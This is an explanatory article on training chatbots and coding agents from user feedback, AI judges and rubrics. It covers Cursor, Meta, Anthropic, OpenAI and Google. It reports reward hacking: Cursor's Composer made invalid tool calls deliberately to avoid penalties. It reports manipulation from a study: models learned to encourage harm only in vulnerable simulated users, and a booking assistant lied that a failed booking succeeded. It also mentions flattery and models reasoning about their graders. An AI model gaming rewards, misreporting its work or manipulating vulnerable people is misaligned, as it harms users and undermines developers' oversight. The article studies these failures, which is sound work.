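If people in the control group used the product on 20% of days, a gain of 8.8% would raise this to about 21.8%. If active users sent 50 messages a week, a 19.4% gain in depth would mean about 10 more. Neither gain measures whether users were better off. People might return because a character cheers them up or helps them practise a language, but they might also return because they are lonely and find it hard to stop.

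Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on entertainment, social connections and well-being, but they report no measure of users' well-being, and each test lasted only a week. They do report some changes that users probably wanted, such as a fall in violations of a character's instructions, from 26.6% of responses in test chats with V2 to 5.8% with V8. But V7 scored lower than the Llama model it was built from on a set of hard mathematics problems (50.5% against 68.0%) and on a programming test (66.6% against 86.0%). This trade-off may be acceptable for a character chatbot, but it would not be for a general assistant.

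Engagement is an even worse guide to quality when people have a task to finish, because the conversation ends if the assistant's first answer solves the problem, whereas a poor answer may lead to three complaints. Meta's continuation signal would count the first complaint in the assistant's favour, while Cursor tries to detect dissatisfied follow-ups and reduce them. Developers therefore have to decide what a reaction means in their own product before they can turn it into a reward.

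### Retraining within hours

Cursor has published the shortest training cycles of these companies. For Tab, it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next training step. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a simple case in which Tab should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is

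0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a policy that maximises reward learns when to make no suggestion. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had far fewer bad ones to reject. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 75 to about 54 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

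*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, in a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version for any serious decline before releasing it. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data stays close to the current policy. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5. It notes that credit assignment, working out which steps in a long session deserve the reward, is becoming harder as sessions grow to hundreds of thousands of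 tokens.

Composer found at least two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since code it had not written could not lower its score. Cursor caught this change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Otherwise, the rate of editing would have dropped sharply.

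Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation but also easier to detect, because real users notice when their work isn't done. This argument is reasonable for code that fails to run, but much weaker for faults that users enjoy or cannot see. For example, the GPT-4o update reached users after its flattery had looked like an improvement in the A/B tests.

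### Manipulation of vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues tested how training on user feedback affects a model when some users reward harmful behaviour. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with ordinary safety training and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the simulated users rated the latest model's responses, and the researchers used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

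The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In the second, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users could not see the error. The third involved people undecided about a risky action, and the fourth involved political questions.

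Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The therapist encouraged violence and drug use. When a booking failed, the booking assistant claimed it had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip so that the failure would not matter. The policy told undecided users less about the risks of the harmful action, and they took it more often. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

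The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to recognise them from background details and encourage only them. Suppose vulnerable users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for caution, and everyone else does the reverse. Cautioning everyone earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while encouraging the vulnerable users and cautioning the rest earns 1.00. An A/B test would show this as a small improvement in satisfaction, because the harm falls on too few people to affect the average.

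The remedies were unreliable. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes the policy learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

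These results show what such training can produce, but not how often it happens. The researchers wrote profiles implying that the vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, which made these users easier to identify than most real people would be. They also acknowledge that the experiment with undecided users was unrealistic, because it assumed that those who took the harmful action would have a good experience and give higher ratings.

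Newer evidence from real products supports parts of the argument. After an update, GPT-4o's responses validated users' anger and impulsive plans, though OpenAI was unsure how much the reward based on thumbs ratings contributed. Meta's thumbs-up classifier, trained on real clicks, learned to favour flattery. Composer's broken tool calls resemble the targeting in the therapy experiment, because the model misbehaved only in situations where this raised its reward. None of these companies has reported a model that singled out vulnerable people, but a company that looks only at average satisfaction would be unlikely to notice one.

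### Users who are also experts

Some products have users who can carefully compare replies as part of their job. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb in which 40 customer-support workers saw two suggested replies while handling real cases. They marked which was better and by how much, whether they would use it, and what information was missing. The trial covered more than 5,000 cases and provided fresh comparisons from people who knew the company's policies and had to deal with the customer afterwards. It also cut the time needed to update the models from three months to weeks.

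The system's helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713, compared with 0.691 after training on comparisons collected outside live work. All three scores come from test cases in the live trial, which favours a system trained on similar cases.

A further experiment shows why it helps to record what people do as well as what they prefer. Training on the workers' stronger preferences raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers kept only replies the workers had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy rose to 0.137. The workers may have liked some replies they could not safely send to a customer. Most assistants have no such group of users, and few people would compare two answers and explain their choice in the middle of a task.

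### Permission to train on chats

In late 2024, Anthropic did not train on its customers' conversations by default, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024). Exceptions included conversations that a user had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In August 2025, the company began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The new terms apply only to new or resumed conversations, and the company keeps data for up to five years if a user agrees to training.

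Under the current rules, Anthropic may use a consumer's chats for training if the person has allowed it, if the conversation has been flagged for safety review, or if the person has submitted it as feedback. Someone who has refused training can therefore still contribute a conversation by rating a response with a thumbs up or down. When a user gives feedback, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. It does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user has turned training on. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on data from its business products or the API by default, except for feedback that customers submit.

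OpenAI also lets ChatGPT users decide whether it may use their data to improve its models. Its simulated deployments used about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who allowed this and with identifying information removed. In its April 2026 account of GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists user-provided information among its sources of training data, but does not say how much of that data is chats or ratings.

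Nie and colleagues describe rules and models that check conversations with Meta's social chatbots for identifying information and keep it out of annotation and training. They do not describe how users consent to the use of their chats.

A company with permission to train on a conversation can do so without treating the user's reaction as a preference label. OpenAI took prompts from its Playground for InstructGPT but paid raters to judge the answers, and Meta's annotators likewise ranked responses to prompts from real chats. A company can also use conversations as examples to imitate or as material for tests. Anthropic may use flagged ones to train models that detect violations of its usage policy. Privacy terms describe only what a company may do with chats, so they aren't evidence that today's Claude or ChatGPT learns from each user's approval.

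## Using AI judgements in place of human labels

Paid raters take days to return a batch of comparisons. User reactions arrive faster, but they are less careful and often reward the wrong things. A language model can compare two responses under written instructions in seconds, so developers can use it to label responses the policy has just written. Its labels reflect how it applies the instructions, so they may differ from the choices people would make.

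In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) saw visible changes in a model's behaviour after about 2,000 training steps, each using 128 newly written pairs of responses. That is 256,000 comparisons, more than twice the number of helpfulness comparisons used to train Anthropic's assistant of April 2022. If 40 raters each needed a minute per comparison and worked eight hours a day, they would take about 13 days, and the training hardware would sit idle for more than three minutes at every step.

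### How a model makes a comparison

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe a simple procedure that Anthropic used:

1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Response A recommends an app for the purpose. Response B declines, explaining that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
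2. The software puts the conversation and both responses into a multiple-choice question, along with a written principle. One of Anthropic's principles asks for the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The question stops just before the answer. The software reads off the probabilities that the judging model gives to "(A)" and "(B)", which might be 0.02 and 0.06.
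4. It rescales these to add up to 1, so B has a 75% chance of being the better response.
5. The pair and its label then train a reward model, or train the policy directly through a loss such as DPO's.

The 75% is a soft label. A hard label would record only that B won. If p is the soft label and d is the reward model's score for B minus its score for A, the training loss is

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d).

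With a soft label p, the loss is lowest when the gap d equals ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.10 for a label of 75%. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Soft labels gave much better results at Anthropic, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering made it more accurate, but it then committed to one option, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. A label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 between the two responses, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the largest gap to about 0.4.

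The order of the two responses can also affect the judge's choice. Guo and colleagues had their judge score each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose a judge would give A 55% if order had no effect, but adds 10 percentage points to whichever response comes first. A then gets 65% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, which averages to 55%.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's next documented step towards Claude, published in December 2022, replaced only some of the human labels. Training still used human comparisons for helpfulness, but a model made the comparisons for harmlessness, following 16 principles that the researchers wrote and called a constitution.

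The April assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would explain its objections. They also wanted to be able to change its objectives without collecting new labels. Finally, they wanted to state those objectives in a form people could read, because nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of comparisons.

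The first phase used supervised training. It began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it usually complied with harmful requests. Given the wifi request, it recommended an app. The software then prompted the model to criticise its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it accordingly, and repeated this to get four revisions. The researchers did this for 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a model had written the rest. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

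The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them. The researchers kept the criticisms in case they made the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The second phase used reinforcement learning. The model from the first phase wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A pretrained language model then chose between them by the procedure above, using a principle drawn at random each time. The researchers combined these 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained one preference model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

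This phase sampled new responses as the policy trained but did not collect new labels. The judge labelled the first-phase model's responses once, and the preference model then stayed fixed while the policy changed. Policies trained for too long became overoptimised. They were harsh, or answered hostile prompts with "you are valid, valued, and cared for", much as earlier policies had kept recommending therapy. The remedy took less work this time, because rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation seemed to help.

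Crowdworkers made about 18,000 comparisons of the resulting models in live conversations. They found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human labels alone. These models were also almost never evasive.

However, the test favoured the AI labels. Workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, but the human harmlessness labels came from the earlier project, whose instructions had probably favoured evasive responses. The models also started from different points, because only the new ones had learned from the revisions. A fairer test would have collected new human labels under the new instructions. The result is good evidence that a model can apply a written standard well enough for its labels to be used in training, but weak evidence that it judged harm better than people did.

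### A new label at every training step

Guo and colleagues removed the delay between writing a response and labelling it. In their method, online AI feedback, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the policy takes a training step with DPO or a similar loss. The cycle repeats with the updated policy. The judge assesses every new pair directly because there is no reward model. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of three Google models in the experiments, and the judge was PaLM 2-L, the largest.

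On summaries of Reddit posts, offline DPO trained on human comparisons got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps, while the online version kept improving. Human raters preferred the online version's summaries 64% of the time and the offline version's 8%, and rated the rest as ties. The online version also won by 59% to 20% on helpfulness and by 60% to 4% on harmlessness.

These results combine the effects of fresh samples and a different judge. The researchers repeated the summary experiment with smaller judges, which helps separate the two. The table shows how often Gemini Pro, another Google model, preferred the online policy's summaries to those of each alternative.

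| Judge used in training | Against the SFT model | Against offline DPO on human labels | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the policy | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% | 87% |

When the judge was no larger than the policy, training on fresh samples did worse than training on old human comparisons. The online version's large lead therefore depended on a strong judge as well as on fresh samples. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained with the smallest judge beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

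Another experiment kept the online DPO procedure but took its labels from a fixed reward model trained on AI judgements. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons against one trained on labels directly from PaLM 2-L. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model judging unfamiliar responses less accurately. A general-purpose judge was not trained specifically on an old policy's responses, so this problem should affect it less. But like a fixed reward model, it adds no new information about what people want.

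An AI judge's instructions are easy to change. When Guo and colleagues prompted the judge to prefer helpful but very short responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human raters' quality scores for its responses also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the SFT model's 3.19.

If the judge is much stronger than the policy, the policy might learn as much by imitating it. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) studied pipelines in which GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT examples and GPT-4 supplied the feedback. Almost all of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from this mismatch between the two models, and SFT on GPT-4's answers did better than the existing AI-feedback pipelines. A developer with a strong judge should therefore try imitation first. This objection applies less to Constitutional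 AI, whose main judge was a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant.

### Program-checked rewards and rubrics

A program can score some responses without comparing them, by running code against tests or checking the answer to a mathematics problem, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero. Such checks stay accurate as the policy changes, but they cover only what their author thought to test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded code for passing two simple tests, it became harder for people to evaluate.

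A rubric extends the idea to requests with no single right answer. It lists criteria for a good response, usually with points for each, and an AI grader decides which ones the response meets. A rubric for the Moon-landing prompt might award three points for accuracy, two for using words a six-year-old knows, and one for staying under 60 words, which a program can count. An accurate physics lecture would earn 3 of the 6 points, and the plain story would earn all 6. People can write and check the criteria once, and the grader can apply them to every response the policy generates. Anthropic's 2022 principles resemble a very short rubric that stays the same for every prompt.

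This rubric can't distinguish between two plain stories that both earn 6 points, so a group of such stories would give GRPO no training signal. A comparison can still record that people like one story better, even if they can't explain why. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for customers who tune Gemini on their own data, recommends comparisons for subjective preferences that are hard to define with labels or teach through supervised fine-tuning alone.

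Developers can combine tests, rubrics and preference scores. For a coding assistant, they could use tests to reject programs that fail, a rubric to check whether the explanation covers the user's question, and a preference score to rank the remaining responses. The weight given to each would shape the assistant's behaviour, as with OpenAI's reward signals for GPT-4o.

### Errors that an AI judge repeats

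Bai and colleagues tested models as judges on comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers. The models chose correctly well over 90% of the time on 221 existing comparisons, so the team wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. On the combined set, the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Today's models are far more capable, so understanding a principle is probably no longer the main difficulty. But the researchers had decided the right answers in advance, and there is often no right answer when an ordinary user chooses between two good responses.

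An agreement rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. If an AI judge consistently prefers longer responses, collecting more labels won't average out that bias, just as it won't average out errors that human raters share. Varying the instructions can help a little. At Anthropic, drawing from 16 principles made the preference model noticeably more robust than using the same one for every label, though all the labels still came from the same kind of model.

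Guo and colleagues' online policy wrote much longer responses than the alternatives, which could have raised its scores. They grouped the summaries by length and found that human raters still scored the online policy's higher within each group, so length could not explain its whole lead.

A judge may also favour responses that resemble its own. The risk is greatest when the policy, the judge and the final evaluator come from the same family of models, because a habit they share can pass every check. Guo and colleagues' results allow a rough test. Gemini Pro preferred the online policy's summaries to those of offline DPO 82% of the time, and human raters did so 78% of the time if we divide ties equally. Gemini Pro therefore can't have favoured these summaries much more than people did, but the summaries were short and came from a small model. Raychev and colleagues could not rule out such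 a bias in their experiments on creative writing.

A capable policy may also reason about its grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card for those two models, covers a section on "verbalized grader awareness". A policy that works out a grader's criteria can aim for those instead of the user's goal. An AI judge with fixed instructions is probably easier to predict than a changing group of raters.

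Human labels are most useful for correcting the AI judge. Raters can recheck a sample of its choices, particularly on new kinds of response, and developers can then revise its instructions. For specialist work, where qualified people are scarce, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests methods that use an expert's written comments to guide a cheaper judge. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write alignment research plans. Another copy of Haiku was the judge, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert.

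The experiment measures how many expert judgements each method needs and how much it recovers of the performance gap between training on the cheap judge's scores and training on the expert's. If those two baselines scored 40 and 60, a method that scored 55 would recover 75% of the gap. Because the expert was also a model, the experiment shows how well one AI judge can stand in for a better one, but not whether human specialists would agree with either.

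People also have to choose the principles. Bai and colleagues described their choice as fairly ad hoc and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the list. They also warned that automating supervision could obscure how a system reaches its decisions. A short list of principles is easier to examine than a large collection of labels, but readers still need to see how the AI judge applies it.

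### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Google has stated most plainly that it trains on human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the model's post-training data, alongside data for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Google (2026) repeated this in a July summary of Gemini's training data. "Human-preference data" could mean anything from a fixed collection of old comparisons to weekly judgements of the current model. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google no credit for disclosing how it acquires data, partly because Google had introduced its list of methods with "for example", so the list might not have been complete.

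Anthropic still has people choose between responses, according to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It also lists synthetic data from other models among Opus 5's training data. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training section of the system card for Claude Fable 5.2, released that November, and those of earlier cards.

Human preferences probably still contribute to Claude's training, but they may serve mainly to test models or check AI judges. The constitution that guides Claude's post-training has the same name as the 2022 list of principles, but this does not establish that an AI judge now uses it to label comparisons. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, as undisclosed.

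OpenAI's September 2026 statements about GPT-6 Astra are less specific about preferences. OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment in the launch announcement. Its public summary of the training content lists public data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and human-generated text. Human-generated text could mean web pages or example answers by raters, so the phrase is not evidence that people compared answers. The reinforcement learning could likewise have used rewards from people, AI judges or programs.

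Meta used paid annotators' rankings to train its social chatbots, but it built those chatbots on Llama 3.1, so their training is not evidence of how Meta trains its later Muse models.
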